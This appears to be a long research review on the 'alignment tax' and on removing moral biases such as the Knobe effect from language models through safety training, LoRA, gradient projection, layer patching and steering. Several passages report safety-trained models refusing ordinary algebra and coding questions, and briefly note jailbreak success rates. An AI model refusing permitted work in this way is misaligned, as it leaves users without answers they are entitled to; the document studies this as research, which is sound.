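Even that edit can have side effects if the two numbers aren't fully separate. Suppose a one-unit increase in real damage raises the first number by 0.95 and the second by 0.30, because worse events usually come with harsher words. Condemnation then rises by 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.30, or about 1.08, before the edit and by 0.95 after it. The edit removes the effect of wording but also makes the model about 12% less sensitive to real damage. This loss grows with the overlap between the two numbers, regardless of when the connection formed.

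Changing the model's behaviour through its prompt can have a similar side effect. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3 and Meta's chatbot acted more in line with their own judgements when they reasoned about the stakes first. But in a separate set of scenarios, where obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, the same reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards obeying the rule. In Meta's chatbot the effect was about a seventh as large as before, and the model tended to contact whoever could approve an exception. Testing only the first set would have made the reasoning step look like a plain improvement.

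Cutting a connection also leaves the representation in place, so later finetuning could reconnect it. Itzhak and colleagues suggest working on pretraining instead, for instance by excluding the training examples that contribute most to a bias. That would be expensive, and it may be a poor remedy when the model needs the representation for other purposes, such as recognising slanted language. A developer who keeps the representation and edits the connection therefore has to test for the bias after every further round of finetuning, including rounds unrelated to morals.

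## Whether alignment training itself weakens reasoning

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often lowers the model's scores in mathematics, science and following instructions. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax in models trained to reason at length. Its size depends heavily on the training method, so much of it is probably avoidable. The evidence comes from open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of it concerns refusals, so it bears only indirectly on moral biases.

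Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax on a fixed set of tests as

tax = score before alignment training − score after it.

*SAVeR²* (2026) counts only losses, so a model that improves has a tax of zero instead of a negative one. The choice of starting model matters more. Sun's formula starts from a pretrained model, but the experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their developers had already finetuned. The results therefore measure the tax of extra safety training and leave out the effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant. That effect can be positive, as in Raimondi's comparison, where finetuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by five points.

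### What can fake or hide a loss

Finetuning probably didn't teach Llama five points' worth of academic facts. A pretrained model may have learned an answer but fail to give it in the form the exam requires, so finetuning can raise the score by making existing knowledge easier to elicit. The higher score can hide a real loss, because if finetuning erases what a model needs for 4 questions in 100 but gets it to answer 9 others correctly, the score still rises by 5 points.

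*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if an ability returns when the model is shown a few worked examples, training had only suppressed it, not erased it. The test is worth running, but the examples can also teach the model the ability again, and a model that still fails may just need better examples.

The prompt can distort the comparison too. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) noticed that a standard coding test began each answer for the model with a sentence announcing a Python script. This sentence led a safety-trained model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused, and it made a reasoning model skip its reasoning. It therefore hid a loss in the safety-trained model and caused one in the reasoning model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the sentence, and they suspect that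 it distorted an earlier comparison.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) describes an apparent drop in accuracy that was mostly due to answer style. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer some answers about company filings over others. Partway through training, the model's accuracy at extracting details such as the section of a filing appeared to fall to 61.6%. Most of the "errors" were differences such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% with a scorer that ignored them.

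Refusals can also look like ignorance. After one of Sun's training runs, Llama's score on GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, fell from 22.90% to 10.27%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the scorer accepted, perhaps because it refused. The drop is weak evidence about its knowledge of science, especially as its original score was also close to what guessing would give.

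Alignment training can also have harmful effects that accuracy doesn't measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how often ten sampled answers to a question all fall into a single cluster. The rate was 4.0% for the chatbot Zephyr and 0.5% for Tulu 3. When this happens, a user who asks several times can't use disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt, even if the model's first answers are as accurate as before.

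### The first repairs

The idea of an alignment tax dates to Askell and colleagues (2021), according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They finetuned GPT-3 on example answers and then on people's rankings of its outputs. People preferred answers from a finetuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang's team reported only "minimal performance regressions" on public language benchmarks.

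One of their training methods included a repair for those regressions. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, it combined learning from preferences with continued practice on pretraining text. In simplified form,

total loss = preference loss + γ × loss on pretraining text.

When γ is zero, the model learns only from preferences. A larger γ penalises the model more for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, which protects the abilities it uses to predict that text.

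A cheaper repair needs no extra training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies models whose weights are an average of those before and after alignment:

averaged weights = α × weights before + (1 − α) × weights after.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that preference training somewhat weakened Lin's models at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the repairs Lin's team tried, model averaging worked best, though a slight loss remained. Adapting a theory of classification, the team explains that when two tasks are similar, an averaged model can draw on a wider set of features than either original. If this is right, averaging works partly because alignment and other tasks overlap, so its success is not evidence that they are separate.

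### Safety training on reasoning models

Larger losses appeared in models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question gets the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") and then a refusal. In SafeChain, each answer follows a long chain of reasoning. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

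| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.80 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% under SafeChain amounts to three problems and could be noise. The drop under DirectRefusal is too large and too consistent to explain that way, and it left the model performing worse than it did before it was trained to reason.

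It is less clear whether the model lost reasoning ability or picked up a habit of refusing. DirectRefusal trains it on a thousand examples of one short thought followed by a refusal, and it may have begun to respond to algebra questions the same way. Huang's team counted correct answers without separating refusals from failed attempts. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that other models trained on the same data refused coding questions, which suggests that refusals were part of the problem here. Either way, the user doesn't get a correct answer, but a habit of refusing would probably be easier to fix than damaged reasoning.

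Results from two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model show that safety gains do not come with a fixed loss of reasoning. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by about one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points, while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO-32B's reasoning got worse without the model becoming safer, which is hard to explain if safe behaviour causes the loss.

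Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how much of the model could move. They used LoRA, the method of small added weights from Itzhak's cross-tuning experiment. For a table of weights W, the new table is

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A.

B and A are thin tables, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training can change 16 million numbers independently. With r = 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training sets only 8,000 numbers.

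The comparison covered three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, tested on mathematics, science and coding. Full training again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 training made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. Reasoning dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on coding, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

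### Whether the loss belonged to the method

If one training method weakens reasoning and another doesn't, we can blame the first method rather than the behaviour it trains only if both methods produce the same behaviour. Otherwise, the second method may have avoided the loss by changing the model's behaviour less.

Sun's experiments show why this condition matters. Sun trained the two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then on preferences, and compared several repairs. In the table, a higher StrongReject score means safer answers to harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

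| Training | Llama, StrongReject | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, StrongReject | Qwen, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.59 | 67.28 | 44.83 | 64.33 |
| Plain safety training | 99.87 | 43.25 | 95.53 | 51.94 |
| Weights averaged afterwards | 83.29 | 62.11 | 73.44 | 60.44 |
| General data mixed in | 75.73 | 59.15 | 73.16 | 56.93 |
| LoRA | 99.93 | 16.82 | 100.00 | 29.39 |
| Gradient projection | 94.48 | 57.67 | 97.14 | 63.96 |

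On Llama, averaging the weights recovered about 19 of the 24 points lost on IFEval but erased about 17 of the 43 points gained on StrongReject. Mixing in general data had a similar tradeoff. These results don't show that the loss was unnecessary, because both methods also reduced safety.

Sun's own method, gradient projection, provides better evidence that safety training can preserve general ability. A gradient is the direction of weight change that raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Before each safety step, the method removes whatever part of the step would also affect the loss on a small set of general examples. If a model had two weights, the safety step were (3, 4), and only the first weight affected the loss on the general examples, the method would take the step (0, 4). On Qwen, this gave a higher StrongReject score than safety training without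 projection and kept the IFEval score close to its original value.

The same run left Qwen's MMLU score at 70.64, below both the starting 73.50 and the 72.14 after plain training. The method protects only the abilities its general examples represent, and only for small steps. When Sun's team ran preference training alone, with general examples only about truthfulness, Qwen kept its score on factual questions but followed instructions slightly worse than after plain training. Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a similar projection to reinforcement learning and report no loss in mathematics, coding or following instructions. A developer would still have to check abilities that these examples and tests don't cover.

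Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result comes closest to meeting the condition, since the data were the same and the safety scores comparable. It shows that those three models could learn to refuse the tested requests without most of the loss in reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so their result doesn't show that the two methods taught equally robust refusals. Sun's team tested one automated jailbreak on Qwen. It succeeded 82% of the time before safety training, 32% after training by imitation, and 26% when they added gradient projection. The gentler method therefore did not produce weaker safety against that attack.

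LoRA does not always prevent this damage. In Sun's table it did far more damage than full training, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it no longer gave a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so less tolerant of interference. They may be right, but the experiments also differ in models, data and training method, which could explain the different results.

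Yuan's results are another warning against judging an intervention by its size. That training adjusted only 0.034% of Qwen3.5-4B's parameters and taught the model nothing about refusals. It mostly rewarded long, detailed answers over vaguer ones. Yuan then ran three tests of 160 items each on eight training runs:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
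| Writing a structured request to a tool | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

The average loss of about 11 points is not representative of any of the three tests. On the sorting test, 10.6% of the model's final answers were categories it had invented, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Counting all of these as correct would still leave accuracy almost 20 points below where it started, so formatting does not explain most of the loss on this test. Yuan suspects that accuracy fell most on the sorting test because its one-label answers were least like the long answers in the training data, but three tests are too few to establish this.

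### What a loss says about separation

Training can weaken one ability while teaching another even if the two rely on different parts of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove this for a simple mathematical model with two tasks that depend on entirely different parts of the input. The model learns the first task and then trains on the second, with all weights free to change. In the second task's data, the part of the input that the first task needs contains only faint noise. The weights learned for the first task turn that noise into small errors, so training shrinks those weights until the model has lost the first task entirely. Real training stops long before that point, but the same effect could explain some of the alignment tax.

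With LoRA, the old task survives much better. If the update has enough rank to learn the new task, the damage to the old one is at most roughly

C × (spare rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the old task).

C is the error of a model with no information about the old task, and spare rank is the rank beyond what the new task needs. Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions in the weights the old task is spread over. With a spare rank of 2, the limit is about 13% of C if the intrinsic dimension is 15.5, and under 2% if it is 118.5. However, the proof assumes that the two tasks use separate parts of the input, so it can't be evidence that safety and reasoning are separate in a real model.

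*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Robin Young, 2026) treats the overlap between safety and ability as something to measure rather than assume. It describes a model's activations as containing a direction for safety and a set of directions for ability. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the ability directions. If the safety direction has length 1 and its projection has length 0.3, the rate is 0.09. The theory assumes that simple directions represent both safety and ability, which is more plausible for refusal than for something as broad as reasoning.

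A result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) might seem to make some tax unavoidable. For each prompt, an ideally trained model satisfies

reward gained = λ × divergence from the original model.

Divergence measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers have changed, and the constant λ sets how strongly training discourages that change. A model can't earn more reward without changing its answers. But the equation holds for each prompt separately. If every answer to a mathematics question earns the same reward, the ideal model answers that question exactly as before. A real model can still get worse at mathematics, either because some answers do earn more reward (short ones, for instance) or because the same weights handle both mathematics and harmful requests.

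### Adding a behaviour and removing one

Even if a safety method did not weaken reasoning at all, this would not show that an engineer could remove a moral bias without weakening reasoning. A developer who adds refusals with a rank-1 update and saves that update can later subtract it to restore the old weights exactly, provided nobody has trained the model in between.

Now suppose the developer keeps training the model, and it learns to put warnings in its chemistry answers. The refusal training has already created an internal signal for danger, so the new training uses it. Adding the signal didn't harm other behavior because nothing else depended on it yet, but deleting it now removes the warnings along with the refusals.

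Moral biases such as the Knobe gap are more like the second case. They appeared during long finetuning runs that also taught the model to follow instructions, and there is no separately saved update for an engineer to subtract.

Even if adding a behavior through alignment training weakens a model's reasoning, that doesn't mean removing the behavior will weaken it further. If full finetuning has overwritten weights that the model needed for algebra, deleting the refusals may do no further harm, but it won't restore the model's ability to do algebra.

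Refusing is also unusually simple to learn. DirectRefusal teaches one fixed response to one kind of request, and a rank-1 update was enough for it. To lose the Knobe gap, a model has to treat harm and help alike when judging intention but still distinguish them in almost every other judgment. An equally small change may not be enough for this.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) studies something closer to moral judgement. It tested four language models on 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action, and measured how interventions that strengthened one value affected the others. Interventions that changed the target value by similar amounts had very different effects on the rest. Similarly, two edits could shrink the Knobe gap by the same amount, but one could also change how the model weighs loyalty against honesty. Measuring the gap and the MMLU score would not reveal that difference.

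## The layer-patching experiment that removed the Knobe effect

Raimondi and colleagues tried to remove a moral bias, the Knobe effect, from three finetuned assistants. They replaced each model's residual stream at a single layer with that of its pretrained version, which nearly eliminated the Knobe gap. Average scores on four benchmarks fell by at most 1.5 points. But the patch changes much more of the model than one layer, and it reversed most of finetuning's effect on MMLU scores.

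### The gap before and after finetuning

The team kept the wording of the prompts the same in all 283 runs. For each run they drew a new temperature between 0.85 and 1.15. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. The table gives the average ratings for harmful and helpful side effects.

| Model | Harm and help, pretrained | Gap | Harm and help, finetuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
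| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63, 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97, 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56, 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76, 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83, 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83, 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap grew in all six models. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that finetuning amplifies the bias in proportion to a model's ability to absorb abstract moral ideas. The three Gemma models fit this explanation, but the two Llama models have nearly the same gap, even though one is about eight times the size of the other.

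In most of these models, finetuning changed the gap between the harm and help ratings less than it raised the ratings overall. Mistral's intentionality rating rose by 4.45 points for harm and 2.84 for help, so the gap widened by only 1.61. The help rating fell only in the largest Gemma.

The pretrained models, which supply the patch's "unbiased" activations, may have shown low gaps because they hardly used the stories, rather than because they judged impartially. If a model picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random for every story, its averages over 40 stories would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.50. For the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation was 0.59 to 0.62. The comparison is rough because answers within a run may not be independent.

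### How the patch works

The procedure tries the layers one at a time. For layer l and one scenario, it has three steps:

1. Run the pretrained model on the prompt and store its residual stream after layer l.
2. Run the finetuned model on the same prompt and overwrite its residual stream after layer l with the stored one.
3. Let the finetuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the rating.

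Doing this for all 80 scenarios and subtracting the average help rating from the average harm rating gives one patched gap per layer. The lowest patched gap was 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 0.03 for Gemma-2-9B. The paper gives patched gaps only for these three models, so it is unknown whether the method would work on Gemma-2-27B, which had the largest unpatched gap.

The residual stream after layer l is a running total:

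stream after layer l = initial vectors + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₗ,

where c₁ is what the first layer adds, and so on. Overwriting the stream replaces the whole total. To test layer 11 alone, an experimenter would have to swap c₁₁ and keep the finetuned versions of c₁ to c₁₀.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. With the patch at layer 11, the finetuned model's first 11 layers still run, but their computations don't affect the answer. The outputs are those of a hybrid model with pretrained layers 1 to 11 and finetuned layers 12 to 32. Raimondi and colleagues' method changes no weights, but copying the pretrained weights into the first 11 layers would produce the same answers.

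A patch after the last layer leaves almost nothing of the finetuned model, so the gap should be close to the pretrained model's 0.24, 0.06 or 0.51. Some reduction in the gap was therefore almost inevitable. The experiment is informative because a patch well below the last layer was enough to remove the Knobe effect.

### What happened to the benchmarks

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, left testing for side effects to future work. The second, from December 2025, added four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues), MMLU, and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). A third version, from 2026, lists the patched layers as 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma. The table gives the percentage-point change from the finetuned model to the patched one.

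| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.26 | −0.24 | −3.74 | −0.65 | −1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.25 | +3.29 | +5.92 | −9.83 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +1.81 | −0.69 | −2.27 | −4.80 | −1.49 |

Raimondi and colleagues describe these as "minor regressions around 1%", which is defensible because no benchmark collapsed and the patched Llama and Gemma still average about 2.2 points more than their pretrained versions. Earlier attempts to remove biases did visible harm. Bashir, Chandna and Sen (2025) found in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* that removing the components behind biased outputs also affected how models recognised names and judged whether sentences were grammatical, because those tasks shared important components with the bias. Patching should do less damage than deletion, since the later layers receive activations that a working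 model computed for the same text.

The averages are a poor guide, though. Mistral's −0.22 combines a loss of almost ten points on TruthfulQA with gains on MMLU and HellaSwag. The gains don't cancel the loss for a user who asks about a common misconception. The pretrained Mistral also scores only 0.35 points below the finetuned one, so even removing the finetuning altogether would barely change the average.

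Comparing the patched models with the pretrained ones explains why Mistral gained on MMLU while the other two lost. The share of finetuning's effect that the patch undid is

share undone = (finetuned − patched) / (finetuned − pretrained).

The paper does not report these shares; they follow from its MMLU scores.

| Model | Pretrained | Finetuned | Patched | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.39 | 68.09 | 64.35 | 80% |
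| Mistral-7B | 59.49 | 53.35 | 59.27 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.04 | 71.93 | 69.66 | 79% |

Finetuning had raised the MMLU scores of Llama and Gemma and lowered Mistral's. The patch removed the finetuned lower layers, along with any benefit or harm finetuning had produced there, and moved all three scores most of the way back. Mistral's gain is therefore not evidence that removing a moral bias makes a model better at academic questions.

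The patched models still differ from their pretrained versions. By the same calculation, patching undid 74% of finetuning's improvement on TruthfulQA for Mistral, 33% for Gemma and only 7% for Llama. Llama's upper layers evidently kept most of that improvement even with pretrained layers beneath them. Llama's patch was also the lowest relative to the model's depth, which may be why it kept more, but three models are too few to confirm this.

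### What these benchmarks leave out

All four benchmarks are multiple choice, so they don't test whether the model can write a paragraph, work through a calculation or follow an instruction such as "answer in two sentences". These abilities are most at risk, because a patch that restores pretrained activations may also make the model respond like a pretrained one. A good MMLU score is weak evidence that a model still follows instructions well, since Sun's plain safety training barely lowered Qwen's MMLU score but made Qwen much worse at following instructions.

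*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence about hybrids like these. In each of five pairs of pretrained and finetuned models, Zhou combined the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and included Llama-3.1-8B and a later Mistral-7B. The 600 prompts covered conversation, formatting instructions and safety. For each prompt, Zhou found the first word on which the two models disagreed and measured how strongly the finetuned upper layers favoured the finetuned model's choice.

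Switching from pretrained to finetuned upper layers moved the score towards the finetuned model's word by 2.44 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) when the lower layers were finetuned, but by only 0.76 when they were pretrained. The switch made that word the top choice in 51.3% of cases with finetuned lower layers and in 22.3% with pretrained ones.

The finetuned upper layers lost about two-thirds of their effect when they received a pretrained model's activations, on prompts mostly unrelated to moral judgement. A patch like the one that removed the Knobe gap therefore probably weakens much of what makes the model an assistant. But Zhou measured single words rather than whole answers, and placed the main cut at about 60% of the model's depth, higher than the patches that Raimondi and colleagues benchmarked. The effect was still present in all five pairs with a cut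 at 40%, which is close to the patches in Mistral and Gemma but above the one in Llama.

The effects of finetuning don't always depend on the lower layers in this way. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B finetuned for mathematics, the upper layers moved the score by 3.43 logits on top of the pretrained lower layers and by 3.28 on top of the finetuned ones. The patch that removes the Knobe gap might therefore leave some other learned behaviours intact, though each would have to be tested.

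### Where in the model the bias arises

Raimondi and colleagues conclude, partly from comparing activations, that the Knobe effect is located in a small set of mid-to-late layers. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, averaged it separately over the harmful and helpful scenarios, and took the absolute difference between the two averages at each layer. The difference was large in the mid-to-late layers of the finetuned models and small in all layers of the pretrained models.

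This map can't show which layer causes the gap. A model computes its rating from the vector at the last token, so if it rates harm and help differently, the two vectors must differ after the last layer, even if the first layer caused the whole effect. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), which looks at why small changes to a prompt make models fail, found that the internal sign of a failure took shape in late layers, but patching had its strongest effect in early ones, at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3-8B.

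The patching results count against the mid-to-late account. With the patch at layer 11, Llama keeps its finetuned layers 12 to 32, which include all the layers where the bias is supposedly located, yet its gap was low. Those layers evidently can't produce the gap from pretrained activations, so the gap depends on changes that finetuning made in the bottom third of the model.

The bottom third of the layers may not produce the gap by itself. Finetuning might, for example, have trained the lower layers to recognise a request for a considered rating and the upper layers to rate harm as more intentional. Patching out the lower-layer change would then remove the gap, even though recognising such a request has nothing to do with morality. It would also affect how the model responds to other requests for ratings.

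There are four ways to combine the two halves of Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper reports gaps for three of them:

| | Pretrained upper layers | Finetuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained lower layers | 0.24 | 0.00 at the best layer |
| Finetuned lower layers | not reported | 1.60 |

The most useful combination would be the missing one, finetuned lower layers with pretrained upper layers. If it gave a gap near 1.60, the finetuned lower layers would be enough to cause the bias. If the gap stayed near 0.24, the bias would need changes in both halves. Zhou recommends that anyone who traces an effect of finetuning to the upper layers also test those layers on the pretrained model's activations.

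In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested such hybrids in both directions on a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Performance was measured by d′, which is 0 when a model's answers don't distinguish the two kinds of text and negative when it tends to swap them. The pretrained Apertus model scored 0.43, and the version finetuned on example answers scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the pretrained model and the rest from the finetuned one scored 0.59, removing the decline. The reverse hybrid, with 8 finetuned layers followed by 24 pretrained ones, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, using the first 16 pretrained layers restored the pretrained level, and using the first 6 finetuned layers was enough to produce the full decline.

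The lower layers could therefore transfer the change in both directions. Laubrock still declines to say that the models compute the difference there, because both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models. Mixing the layers had effects of its own, so an experimenter can't attribute all of a hybrid's behaviour to the layers from one original model.

In both Gemma and Llama, patching the best layer made the gap smaller than it was in the pretrained model. Gemma's gap was 3.83 after finetuning, 0.51 in the pretrained model and 0.03 after patching. Llama's was 1.60, 0.24 and 0.00. Restoring the pretrained model's judgement would have left some of the gap, so the extra reduction could come from mixing the two models or from choosing the lowest value among dozens of layers.

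Laubrock also swapped activations at only some of the tokens. Halfway through the layers of both models, swapping them at the text's tokens changed nothing, while swapping them at the question and the answer cue transferred the whole difference. The same test would be easy to run on the Knobe scenarios. If swapping activations at the tokens of Bill's story removed the gap, finetuning would have changed how the model represents the event. If only the swap at the question removed it, finetuning would have changed how the model uses the event in its answer. An engineer would much prefer the second result, because it would suggest an edit that doesn't change how the model represents the story.

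*Weight Patching* (2026) uses activation patching to find where a signal starts to affect the output, and distinguishes this from where training changed the weights, which it finds by swapping weights. The distinction also matters for *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which exchanges one layer's activations between a pretrained Llama 3.2 and a version trained on preferences, then measures how much more probable the preferred answer is than the rejected one. A large effect at a middle layer could again come from changes that finetuning made in earlier layers.

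### Whether a gap of zero means that the bias is gone

Raimondi and colleagues chose the best layer using the same 80 scenarios they used for the final score. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers each, so each model had 32 chances to produce a patched gap near zero. Some of the apparent success may not carry over to new scenarios.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) used a more careful design to patch Gemma-2-2B on short questions about policies, such as whether a rule obliges or merely permits something. For each of two kinds of question, it split 30 pairs of prompts into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for a final test. It compared the chosen layers with 64 random choices of layer and token for each pair. None of the successful layers still passed when the prompt asked for the same judgement in a different style.

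That last result is especially worrying for the Knobe experiment, which used one fixed wording throughout. The team kept the wording fixed so that the comparison with human participants would be clean, which is reasonable for measuring the bias. But a layer patch that removes the gap for "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" might fail if a user asks whether Bill meant to do it.

A model that gives every story the same rating also has a gap of zero. For the patched models, the paper reports only the gap, not the average harm and help ratings or how much the ratings varied.

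The exact values make it hard to rule out that the patched models' answers collapsed in this way. The patching algorithm, as printed, collects one rating per scenario rather than 283. If the ratings were whole numbers, the gap could change only in steps of 1/40, or 0.025. Gemma's 0.03 would then be a one-point difference between the harm and help totals, and the other two results would be exact ties. A model that gives the same number every time would produce a tie, but varied ratings can tie too, especially with 32 layers to choose from. The values are therefore a reason to check for collapse rather than proof of it.

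Such uniformity has occurred in an older language model, GPT-3.5. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) tested it on Knobe's chairman story. In 516 of 520 runs, the model said the helpful side effect deserved "a lot of praise", and in every run it said the harmful one deserved "a lot of blame". The answers were so uniform that the planned analysis was unusable. Someone who compared only the strength of praise and blame would have found almost no difference and might have called the model even-handed. Publishing the average ratings and their spread for each patched model would show whether its answers had become similarly uniform.

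The near-zero gaps and the benchmark scores may also come from different patched models. Raimondi and colleagues ran the benchmarks on "one of the most central layers" with a low patched gap, but they don't say whether these were the layers with gaps of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03. If they weren't, the paper has shown a near-zero gap in one set of patched models and modest average benchmark losses in another. A table of the gap and the four benchmark scores for every layer would show how much bias an engineer has to leave in to keep a given MMLU score.

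No independent team appears to have published a replication. A Metanthropic web page from February 2026 has the same title and reports the same gaps of 3.83, 3.08 and 6.07, with new names for the bias and the patch, so it adds no new evidence. The page also makes a stronger claim, that the bias and general reasoning lie along perpendicular directions inside the models, but it reports no measurement of those directions. If the claim were true, it would be hard to explain why the patch reversed at least about four-fifths of finetuning's effect on MMLU in all three models.

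## Steering moral judgement while the model runs

Layer patching replaces a model's whole residual stream, so it undoes much of finetuning along with the bias. Steering usually changes the stream along only one or two directions, by an amount the engineer chooses. Moderate steering left most benchmark scores roughly intact in three open-weight chatbots with 6 to 7 billion parameters and in a commercial model from 2024. But in a survey of three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, steering one behaviour typically shifted more than twenty others. The most detailed moral experiment steers models between two ethical theories. It doesn't measure the Knobe gap, omission bias or yes–no bias, so it gives only indirect evidence on whether steering can remove these biases.

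### How steering works, and why the dose matters

In its usual form, steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write this as

new stream = old stream + α × n × v.

Here v is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction, n adjusts for the scale of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. Steering adds the scaled vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. To find v, an engineer typically runs the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, then takes the difference between the two sets' average activations.

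Later layers use the stream for many purposes, so a vector that changes one judgement can change others. Suppose a later layer computes how formal an answer should be from a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, and each unit of v adds 0.3 to this sum. Adding 10 units of v then raises the formality by 3. In this simple example, halving the amount of v halves this side effect, but also halves the intended change.

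Large doses also cause damage in another way. Many models rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else in the stream. If the stream has length 100 and the engineer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length becomes √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5. Rescaling then shrinks the original contents by 0.5%. An added vector of length 50 shrinks them by 11%, and one of length 200 by 55%. A real model does much more than rescale, but rescaling alone would keep side effects mild up to some dose and make the damage grow rapidly beyond it.

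Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how steering at different strengths affected Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that newer ones have since replaced. The team used 29 "features", which are directions that an automated method had extracted from the model's activations, and chose ones that seemed related to social bias or political ideology. They varied the strength from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Ong and colleagues likewise found that excessive steering made the text degenerate, so they set a separate limit for each direction. Within those limits, the behaviours they measured changed almost in proportion to the steering strength.

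### What a constant push can correct

Adding the same vector to every prompt is a poor way to close the Knobe gap, because the gap is a difference between two ratings. The invented model rates intentionality as 5 + 0.4 × badness. If an engineer subtracts 5 from the badness of every story, the rating for the worst harm falls from 7 to 5 and the rating for the greatest benefit falls from 3 to 1, so the gap is still 4. In a real model, whose ratings stop at 0 and 10, a large enough vector could close the gap by moving both ratings to the same end of the scale, but this would hardly improve the model's judgement.

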